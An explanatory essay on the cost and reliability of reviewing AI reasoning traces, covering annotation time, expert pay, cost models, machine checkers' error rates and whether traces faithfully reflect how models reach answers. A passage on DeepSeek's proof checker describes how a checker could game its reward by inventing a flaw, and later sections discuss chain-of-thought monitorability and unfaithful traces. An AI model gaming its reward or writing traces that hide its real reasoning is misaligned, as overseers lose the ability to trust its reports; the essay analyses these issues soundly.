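Easier material takes far less time. Annotators for *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) spent about 120 hours checking and revising reasoning steps that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for questions about images and videos. The finished set has 1,340 questions with an average of 4.17 steps each, so they spent about 5.4 minutes per question, or 1.3 minutes per step. The true pace was slightly faster, because the annotators also worked on questions that the researchers later removed.

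Part of the twelvefold difference in time per step comes from less thorough checking. Annotators could mark a question as too complex after five minutes. The 120 hours exclude the researchers' later quality control, in which they inspected a tenth of each annotator's work. If fewer than 10% of those items broke the guidelines, the researchers corrected the mistakes they had found and accepted the rest.

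At these two speeds, producing the 800,000 step labels in OpenAI's PRM800K would take about 17,000 or 215,000 hours. At $60 an hour, it would cost roughly $1 million or $13 million. The actual cost was probably closer to the lower estimate, or below it, because most of the problems were easier than olympiad proofs and many steps were simple.

### Traces with hundreds of steps

In *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) counted the steps in traces from three open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The ranges in the table cover different models, and the last column assumes one minute of review per step.

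| Questions | Steps per trace | Tokens per step | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 14–40 | 35–46 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 95–117 | 34–39 | 1.6–2.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 187 | 39 | 3.1 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 469 | 28 | 7.8 |

At this pace, a reviewer would need nearly eight hours to check one AIME trace. The final answer is a single whole number, which anyone with an answer key can check in seconds.

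These steps are much smaller than those in the olympiad proofs. Belkhiter and colleagues started a new step at each line break, so an average AIME step has only about 20 words. Many steps restate the problem or repeat a check, so a reader can skim them. Applying the olympiad rate of 16 minutes per step would give about 126 hours for one AIME trace, which is far too long to be realistic.

Reading time is a more realistic lower limit. An average AIME trace has about 13,000 tokens, or close to 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, just reading it takes about 40 minutes. A proper check probably takes between 40 minutes and eight hours, depending on how much the reviewer can safely skip.

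Shorter traces would take people less time to review. Belkhiter and colleagues stopped models once they had written a set number of steps of a certain type, such as verification. This cut the number of tokens by 20 to 50%, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a 2% gain to a 12% loss. A 12% loss is substantial, and the missing text may include steps where the model would have caught its own mistake.

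### What reviewers earn

Pay for experts who train and grade AI models varies widely. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, looked at job postings from Mercor, a company that recruits these experts, and found offers from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor said that its average was $86 and that it paid out about $2 million a day.

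Mercor's job listing *Mathematicians* offers $53 to $74 an hour for duties that include analysing a model's reasoning steps for logical weaknesses. Another Mercor listing offers $20 to $30 an hour to people with advanced training in mathematics, computer science and related fields. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

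Pay for similar work also depends on the recruiting platform. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs (December 4, 2026), found that advertised pay for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour across platforms. The roles compared were all open to US residents, but jobs within such a broad category can still differ a lot.

The table applies three wages to the review times above. The AIME row again assumes one minute per step.

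| Work reviewed | Time | At $20 an hour | At $60 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image or video question | 5.4 minutes | $1.80 | $5.40 | $13 |
| One olympiad proof, all rounds | 2.5 hours | $50 | $150 | $375 |
| One AIME trace | 7.8 hours | $156 | $469 | $1,173 |

An AI company pays more than these amounts, because advertised wages exclude the recruiter's margin and the cost of hiring, training and supervising reviewers.

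### A cost model for mixed teams

In 2023, Cai and colleagues calculated what their Manual Correction System cost per question on the SingleEq word problems. They assumed that each call to GPT-3 cost $0.08 and that people earned $7.50 an hour. Solving a problem took a person 60 seconds, while correcting a trace took 30 seconds and so cost $0.0625 in labor.

Their plan called for five candidate answers, one further model call, and a person to correct 40% of the questions:

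6 × $0.08 + 0.4 × $0.0625 = $0.505

Human labour accounts for only 5% of this. The table compares the plan with three alternatives. Satisfaction is an average rating from five users.

| Plan | Cost per question | Seconds | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $0.125 | 60 | 93.2% | 86.4 |
| One model answer | $0.080 | 0.8 | 85.0% | 81.6 |
| Majority vote of ten | $0.800 | 8 | 92.5% | 85.8 |
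| Vote of five, with 40% corrected | $0.505 | 16.8 | 94.1% | 90.8 |

The combined plan was the most accurate. It beat a person working alone by 0.9 percentage points but cost four times as much. Cai and colleagues call that cost acceptable, but by their own figures, a company that cared mainly about money and accuracy would have hired a person and not used the model, unless it needed the work done quickly.

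Their figures probably overstate the model's cost, however. They include a sixth call for every question, although only the corrected ones need it. Counting it only for those lowers the total to $0.457. The price of $0.08 also assumes about 4,000 tokens per call, but the eight worked examples in their arithmetic prompt total only about 500 words. A call may have cost closer to $0.02, which would have made the combined plan about as cheap as a person.

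Wages matter more for expert work. The next table uses the paper's times and its six calls per question, but different prices. Model prices vary too widely to give a single current figure, so the last row uses an assumed price of one cent per call.

| Assumed prices | Person alone | Vote of ten | Vote of five, with 40% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 per call, $7.50 an hour | $0.125 | $0.80 | $0.505 |
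| $0.08 per call, $60 an hour | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.68 |
| $0.01 per call, $60 an hour | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.26 |

At $60 an hour, the combined plan is cheaper than a person alone if a call costs less than about 13 cents. But in the last row, a vote without human help is cheaper still. Adding human correction costs 16 cents more per question and raises accuracy by 1.6 points, so each additional right answer costs about $10.

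These word problems don't need a $60-an-hour expert, and a current model would get almost all of them right. Model calls were the expensive part of the system in 2023, but in this calculation, with cheap calls and expert reviewers, people account for about three-quarters of the cost. Their share would be higher still on harder questions, where a correction would take much longer than 30 seconds.

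The 30-second figure comes from the paper's list of correction times. Correcting individual steps took from 14 seconds on the simplest arithmetic to 62 seconds on the algebra set AQuA, while correcting the whole trace took 32 and 102 seconds, respectively. Time spent is a poor guide to benefit, since people took an average of 36 seconds on the Coinflip task, where correcting steps didn't fix any answers.

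### Problems with the utility function

Cai and colleagues also wanted to calculate the best mix of people and models. They borrowed a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas utility function:

u = h^1.94 × m^2.05

Here h is the amount of human labour, m is the number of model calls, and u is how useful the combination is to the company. The company looks for the highest u it can afford. The researchers estimated the exponents from the satisfaction ratings.

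The formula doesn't suit this problem. Without human labour, h is 0 and so is u, which would make a model working alone worthless, as would be a person working alone. Yet users gave the single model answer a satisfaction score of 81.6 and the person alone 86.4.

It also overstates the value of extra labour. Correcting 40% of the questions instead of 20% doubles h and leaves m unchanged, so utility should rise by a factor of 2^1.94, or about 3.8. In the survey, satisfaction with the combined plan rose only from 88.8 to 90.8.

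The advice on spending is even less plausible. With any Cobb–Douglas function, the best share of the budget for each item depends only on the exponents. For human labour, that share is

1.94 ÷ (1.94 + 2.05) = 49%

The formula puts 49% of a company's budget toward people whether a model call costs eight cents or a hundredth of a cent. If calls became 100 times cheaper, the company would buy 100 times as many and spend the same share on people. The researchers' preferred plan spends 5% on people.

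The satisfaction ratings are weak evidence. For each plan, the researchers used ratings from five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after excluding several others who failed attention checks. The raters scored a random set of examples from 1 to 5. If the paper's reported scores are these averages multiplied by 20, the combined plan beat the person alone by 0.22 points on the original scale. One of the five raters could produce that difference, and the paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied.

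A simpler method would be to compare the cost of an additional right answer with that answer's value. This value differs greatly between a homework problem and a medical diagnosis, so a general satisfaction score can't replace it.

### When the human labels aren't human

All of these calculations assume that the people paid to judge a model's work do it themselves. But Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said they saw this "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter.

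According to internal documents that Cox obtained, some projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and reviewers check the work of others. The reviewers may not use AI themselves. They also may not use software that claims to detect AI-written text because, according to their instructions, it is unreliable. They look for signs of AI use such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

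A contractor who had worked on models for various companies said they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Careless and hostile choices make the honest ones less valuable. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two responses 80% of the time. If a tenth of all choices are random, the overall rate falls to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%

If that tenth comes from people who try to pick the worse response and can tell the two apart as well as the honest raters, the rate falls to 74%. To settle each comparison by majority with the same certainty, a developer would need about 1.4 times as many choices in the first case and 1.9 times as many in the second, which raises the cost per useful label accordingly.

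Buying more labels helps much less when contractors copy their judgements from a model. If several contractors ask the same model about the 29-dollar trace and it misses the eaten eggs, they may all approve 16 × 2 = 32, and their agreement would look like evidence of careful work. The developer would pay an expert's wage for a judgement that a model could have supplied for a few cents, and the label would contain the kind of mistake human review was supposed to catch.

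Pandit and colleagues allowed their olympiad annotators to use AI as an aid, then put the work through three rounds of review, which took up about 40% of the total labour. Reviewers who consult similar models could still miss the same errors as the annotators. Where the rules forbid AI, a developer who can't rely on detection software has to pay people to check for its use, which adds another round to the cost formula.

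Cox doesn't estimate what share of the labels came from AI, and it can't be inferred from dismissals alone, since those include only the people who were caught. The contractors known to have rated ChatGPT's responses were judging whole responses, not individual reasoning steps. Contractors may be more likely to use AI for step labels, because the work is slower and more repetitive, and a model can produce a plausible verdict on every line in seconds.

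## How much of the reviewing can machines take over?

In mathematics, machines can take over most of the reviewing if people have graded enough similar work to train or test them. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared a machine checker's verdicts on university-level solutions with those of experts. The checker agreed with the experts 86% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (89%). The hardest errors to catch are those the checker passes with high confidence, because nothing prompts a person to look at them.

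### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The simplest way to save work is to skip the cases a machine already gets right. Researchers call this active learning, and *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023) is an early application of it to reasoning traces. The disagreement score in the Manual Correction System, from the same year, has a similar purpose.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find another model's mistakes. Their data consisted of preference pairs, which they labelled as follows:

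1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, they take the reward model's score for the chosen response and subtract its score for the rejected one.
4. They keep the labels with a large positive difference and reverse those with the most negative ones. People label doubtful pairs in between.
5. They train the reward model again on the improved labels and repeat the process.

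Suppose the language model preferred the 29-dollar trace to the 26-dollar one, but labelled most pairs like this one correctly. The reward model has learned mainly from the correct labels, so it might score the 29-dollar trace at 0.4 and the 26-dollar trace at 1.2. The difference is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which suggests the label is wrong.

On one dataset of chat responses and one of summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work. It works only if the language model's mistakes are exceptions. If the model always forgot the eaten eggs, the reward model would learn to forget them too, and the wrong label would look safe. As a precaution, people check some of the safest-looking pairs, but they check less than 0.1% of the data, which would reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but probably miss a narrower one. Judging reasoning steps is also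 a different task from choosing between summaries, so the 6–7% figure may not apply to it.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to steps and used no human labellers. Its process reward model makes several separate predictions for each step. A trace needs a label if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the predictions vary too much. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then supplies the label.

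Labelling half of a pool of 100,000 traces this way gave the same score for finding wrong steps as labelling all of them. In a larger run, the method selected 563,030 of about 1.06 million traces, which cut the labelling by 47%. Duan and colleagues measure labelling effort in generated tokens, so these figures don't show how many hours of human work the method would save.

Selecting traces by uncertainty also misses confident mistakes. If the process reward model gives the wrong step 16 − 3 = 12 a 97% chance of being right, and its predictions barely vary, the trace never reaches the labeller. OpenAI looked for these cases when selecting traces for PRM800K, but it needed an answer key to find them.

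### Labelling a step by where it leads

With an answer key, a program can label steps without anyone reading them. A model writes several continuations from each step, and the program counts how many reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team used eight continuations per step and counted a step as correct if at least one reached the right answer.

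The table shows how this might work for three possible first steps in the egg problem. The counts are invented.

| First step | Actually right? | Continuations ending in 26 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has 16 − 3 = 13 eggs to sell | Yes | 8 of 8 | Correct |
| She earns 16 × 2 = 32 dollars | No | 0 of 8 | Wrong |
| She has 16 − 3 = 12 eggs to sell | No | 3 of 8 | Correct |

The last step gets the wrong label because some continuations correct the subtraction or make a second mistake that cancels the first. The method measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, not whether the latest step is correct.

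If each continuation from a wrong step has an independent chance r of recovering, the program labels the step correct with probability

1 − (1 − r)⁸

This probability is 57% when r is 10%, and 94% when r is 30%. On hard problems, the program can make the opposite mistake. If the model can finish from a sound step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 43% of cases, and the program labels the step as wrong. A stronger model would make this second mistake less common, but it would also recover from more wrong steps, so the program would label more of them as correct. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more than one success, and the results got worse.

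They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. The third column of the table gives each version's score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the model located the error in a faulty trace, and how often it marked a sound one as correct. The last column shows how often the model picked a right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven sets of questions.

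| Source of the step labels | Traces | Finding the first wrong step | Choosing among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, despite using less than a third of the data. They came last for choosing answers, but the differences there were small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. Choosing answers is also a poor test of whether a model can judge steps, because a candidate with the right answer counts as a success even if its steps are wrong. On traces that reached the right answer through a faulty step, a model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on an older set of continuation labels.

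Continuation labels were weaker mainly on hard problems. On grade-school problems, the model trained on them scored higher at finding errors than the model trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On one olympiad-level set, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 and recognised only 54% of the sound traces, compared with 86%. We would expect this if many sound steps in its training data were labelled "wrong".

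Zhang and colleagues got much better results by combining the two automatic methods. They kept a trace only if the continuations and the judging model placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A model trained on these traces found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the version trained on PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels. Filtered machine labels could therefore beat that set on this test by early 2025, but the training sets also differed in size and in which models wrote the traces, so the comparison doesn't show that a machine label is better than a human one.

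### Letting a model draft the judgement

A model can also write a first judgement for a person to check. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts grade machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The experts saw each proof with several model-written assessments, which included error analyses and guesses at the first wrong step. They were told not to trust these assessments by default and to base the final label on their own mathematical judgement.

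The warning was probably more necessary than usual. The researchers had selected proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts conflicted, so the experts saw drafts for the cases where a model was least reliable. But a warning is a weak safeguard, and the study didn't compare experts who saw drafts with experts who didn't.

To label new proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had a machine checker analyse each proof several times and point reviewers to possible flaws. They argue that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one from scratch. This is plausible, but it applies only to flaws the checker reports.

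Whether drafts help may therefore depend on whether people also read the steps that the draft doesn't flag. Suppose a person working alone finds 70% of the errors, a draft flags 80%, and the two miss errors independently. Someone who uses the draft but still reads every step would find 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 94%. Someone who reads only the flagged steps, and confirms 90% of the real errors among them, would find 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. That is barely better than working without the draft, but it takes far less time.

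Neither project measured which of these its reviewers resembled, but related evidence suggests some bias. In the experiment where people knew that an AI lacked a crucial fact, they still agreed with it more often after reading its reasoning. Asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the draft would reduce this risk but lose most of the time saved.

### Training a checker to replace the graders

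DeepSeek went further and stopped using human labels partway through training. Its aim was a model that writes proofs. Experts first scored a sample of machine-written proofs at 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The researchers then trained a checker to write an analysis and predict the score. If the expert's score is s and the checker's is s′, the reward is

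R = 1 − |s′ − s|

leaving aside a requirement about format. A checker that gives 0 to a proof worth 0.5 earns 0.5.

This reward depends only on the score, so a checker could get the full reward for a wrong analysis. For the 29-dollar trace, it could falsely claim that the problem never states the price of an egg, give the trace 0, and receive a reward of 1. To prevent this, the researchers used experts' grades of the analyses to train a second checker, which judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the original reward by the second checker's grade, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to 0. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, those grades came from the second checker, which was also part of the training reward.

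Once both checkers worked, they could label new proofs:

1. The first checker analyses a proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the second checker votes several times on whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

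This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well" with expert judgement in quality checks, which is vaguer than an agreement rate. The finished model's proofs are better evidence. Experts who graded them found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

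A proof-writing model can succeed even if some of its training labels are wrong, so these results don't show how many were wrong. The procedure is weakest when every analysis misses a flaw. The flawed proof then gets a 1, and training on that label teaches the checker to accept the same flaw.

Kong and colleagues also trained a checker, using about 2,000 expert annotations, and tested it on 94 proofs it had not seen. The scores are again harmonic means, here of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected. The untrained model scored 61.5. Rewarding it for correct verdicts raised the score to 66.4, and also rewarding it for correct reasons raised it to 69.0. The final version reached 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

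Much of the later improvement came from correcting an imbalance created by targeted review. The researchers had sent the experts difficult cases, most of which turned out to be faulty, so the checker learned to reject too much. After training on more of these annotations, it accepted only 57% of sound proofs. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had approved raised this to 81%. Other checkers trained mainly on doubtful cases are likely to have the same problem.

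Human labels can also be extended to more steps without training a model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, had experts sort 9,841 reasoning steps into types, such as forming a hypothesis or checking earlier work. A program then repeatedly revised a language model's instructions based on where it disagreed with the experts, and the model labelled another 267,693 steps. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 overall but only 0.59 when every type counted equally, because it did worse on rare types. These labels don't cover whether a step is correct. If a model judging correctness also did worse on rare types, that would be a serious problem, because wrong steps are rare in a mostly sound trace.

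### How often checkers miss errors

Pandit and colleagues had experts label olympiad proofs, which provide a hard test for machine checkers. GPT-5 did best of the 29 models tested, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on single steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a checker can't score well by accepting everything.

The paper also reports the harmonic mean of the two rates, 85.8%. Together, the two averages imply rates of about 94% and 79%. The higher rate is presumably for correct steps, since most checkers in the study tended to accept wrong steps rather than reject correct ones. In a trace of 100 steps with 3 errors, a checker with these rates would catch 2.4 of the errors on average and raise 5 or 6 false alarms. This would still save a reviewer a lot of reading, but most of the flagged steps would be correct.

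Other checkers did far worse. The Qwen team's largest process reward model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the harder problems. Llama 3.3 fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step, so their approval carried almost no information. One mid-sized model approved a proof by cases that covered only one case. A high score on easier problems is therefore a poor reason to trust a checker on hard ones.

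Giving a checker more time to reason helped more than asking it repeatedly. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B from low to high improved its score from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Newer models still make both kinds of mistakes. Kong and colleagues had them judge 888 proofs without a reference solution. The table shows how often the models reached the right verdict.

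| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was a strong proof writer, second only to GPT-5.5 at undergraduate level, yet it accepted more than 60% of the faulty proofs. GPT-5.5 caught far more of them but rejected about a fifth of the sound ones. In nearly all of those cases, it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

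A checker can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When a second model compared the checkers' explanations with the experts', GPT-5.5's score on faulty proofs dropped from 73.3 to 55.1. This matters little to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but an explanation that points to the wrong step may be worse than none for someone who wants to repair them.

These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers had removed the easy-to-judge ones. The models are also behind the best available in December 2026. Among the 11 models tested, those that wrote better proofs tended to reject more of the faulty ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 on a shared set of doctoral-level problems). But they weren't consistently better checkers, since some also rejected more of the sound proofs. Stronger models may therefore miss fewer errors but raise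 at least as many false alarms.

Kong and colleagues point out that formal proof systems avoid this uncertainty, because a program can verify every step. That requires a proof in a formal language, but most reasoning traces are in ordinary prose.

### What unanimous approval is worth

Fang and colleagues provide the most useful figures for dividing the work between people and machines. Their checker, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each solution eight times with access to a reference solution, and a single objection was enough to reject it. Experts then graded 600 of the solutions without seeing the checker's results. This sample included extra borderline cases, so the researchers weighted it to represent the full set.

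| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| None | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The strict rule rejected good solutions, since experts accepted more than two-thirds of the solutions that received a single objection. By these figures, accepting solutions with seven or eight approvals would have raised agreement with the experts from 86% to about 89%, the same as the agreement between two experts. It would also have raised the share of accepted solutions that were faulty from about 9% to 12%. Which rule is better depends on whether a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection.

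In the same table, the eight reviews disagreed on 26% of the solutions. If people graded only those and the machine decided the rest, about 95% of all verdicts would match the experts'. I calculated this estimate from the table, assuming that the people grading the disputed solutions would reach the experts' final verdicts, some of which took a third expert to settle.

Most of the remaining mistakes would be solutions that the model approved in all eight reviews but experts would reject. These solutions make up nearly 4% of the total, and more reviews by the same model might not catch them.

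The setting was favourable in two ways. A reference solution makes checking easier, but unsolved problems don't have one. The solutions also came from versions of a fairly small model, whose errors may be easier to spot than a leading model's.

Experts agreed less often on where a solution first went wrong than on whether it was correct. When two experts both rejected a solution, they named the same first wrong step 53% of the time and came within one step of each other 77% of the time. A checker can't score much higher than those rates against one expert's labels, so developers who want machines to take over step labelling may first need clearer rules for what counts as the first error.

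Developers can estimate how often a checker's unanimous approval is wrong on their own problems by having people grade a random sample of the solutions it approved. If 9 of 100 are faulty, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 16%. They then know how far to trust the checker's approval, but not which of the other approved solutions are faulty.

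## Does an approved trace show how the model reached its answer?

An approved trace doesn't by itself show how the model reached its answer. Approval means a person found the steps acceptable, but the model may have produced the answer without using them. In tests, small models often did this on easy problems and less often on hard ones. Even when a trace influences the answer, readers are poor at telling which parts matter.

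### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

To test faithfulness, researchers cut a trace short, delete a step or corrupt one, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the text influenced the answer, but the trace may still leave out some of what the model computed.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In the egg problem, this could mean changing 16 − 3 = 13 to 16 − 3 = 12 and seeing whether the model then answers 24 or still answers 26. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google.

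| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of corruption mattered much less than the task's difficulty. When the researchers changed numbers in multistep arithmetic from the hardest set, the model gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The 40.9% figure may overstate how often the model followed the planted error, because two annotators who checked a sample of these cases thought it had ignored the error in 40% of them.

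The test shows that the model didn't depend on the line with the planted error. Jia and Mu go further and conclude that readers can learn nothing from a trace when the task is easy, because the model isn't using it. That conclusion is too strong, because the question was still in the model's input. A careful student who found a wrong 12 in a solution might also look back at the 16 and the 3 and continue with 13. The result is still a warning for anyone who edits traces, since a model that can disregard a planted error may also disregard a correction.

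Traces may matter more on hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a standard language model performs a limited number of operations in sequence for each token, so a longer calculation requires it to write something down and read it back. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, likewise argue that traces are often unfaithful on easy tasks but should be informative on tasks the model can't do without them.

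Traces on hard problems can still be incomplete or incorrect. Korbak and colleagues note that some relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers to grade-school problems often come with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. So a trace is more likely to contain a bad step on the harder problems, where the model is also more likely to need it.

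### Few steps change the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of single steps without planting errors. They had the model finish each trace 50 times from every step and counted how often it reached the original answer. The effect of a step is

A = P(same answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step)

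In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have misplaced point A. Both sentences look like routine checks. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like the second were rare. In traces from a small model with reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Language models that read the traces were bad at identifying these steps, and training helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55 to 60% mattered in traces with wrong answers, but only 8 to 16% did in traces with right ones. People mostly approve traces that end in right answers, where it is hardest to tell from the text which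 steps mattered.

A step may be needed even if it has no measured effect. If a model would write 16 − 3 = 13 in every attempt, its chance of reaching 26 is the same before and after that step, but the next line may still depend on the 13.

Some steps come too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps, across 314 cases, that models wrote after apparently settling on an answer. The answer never changed during these steps. Genuine checks that find no mistake also leave the answer unchanged, but they would probably find a mistake in at least a few of 314 cases.

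Asking the model to justify each step doesn't seem to help much. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of 100 short texts and had to explain why each step was necessary. It wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the score for how necessary the steps were rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### What readers think a step depends on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can see how the steps of a trace depend on each other. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree read traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for grade-school problems. Each of the 50 questions highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target, and were shown the beginning of the changed sentence as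 a hint.

The researchers had found the true dependencies by deletion:

1. They removed one earlier sentence from the trace and kept everything else.
2. The model wrote the highlighted sentence again, always choosing the most likely token, so that chance played no part.
3. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10.
4. A rating of 2 or less counted as a dependency, and a rating of 8 or more as no dependency. The researchers left out everything in between.

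Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. Taking more time didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but it was the right one only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is below chance, so something in its traces seems to have drawn readers to the wrong sentences.

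In one question, for example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The highlighted sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right earlier sentence to link it to was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model began a different sentence, about what to find first. An earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem may seem the more natural choice, but removing it made no such difference, presumably because the figures were still in the question.

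Levy and colleagues see a fundamental gap between how people read these texts and how models use them. Their results support the narrower claim that people can't predict what will change the model's next sentence. The test didn't measure effects on the final answer, and the models solved all of these problems. The model would probably have calculated James's total as 540 metres with or without the "Hmm".

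The result still matters to someone deciding which step to edit. In short traces, people can often recognise that 16 × 2 = 32 is the wrong step by comparing it with the problem, but the participants could barely predict what the model would do after an edit. Deleting the line may have no effect if the 32 also appears further down, while deleting a harmless remark could change the rest of the model's reasoning. Correcting the wrong step, removing everything after it and letting the model write the rest again is therefore safer than keeping later lines that look unrelated. Running the original and the edited version several times each would show whether the edit made any difference.

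### What outcome feedback does to a trace

Developers train many reasoning models by rewarding right answers. This training might make traces more important to the answer, since the model gets better by reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), shows how much the model's answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut a trace of T tokens after each token k and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the final answer at that point, and p_T the probability after the whole trace, then

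CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives 26 a probability of 0.9 before it writes the trace, and that probability never changes, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the rest, each token in the first half contributes about 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and CIR is about 0.18.

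Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether an outsider can get an answer from the trace alone. The researchers removed the stated answer from each trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the two replies matched. For example, "She has 13 eggs to sell at $2 each" would probably pass, but "Subtract the eggs she eats, then multiply by the price" would fail because the numbers are only in the question. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with wrong or missing steps.

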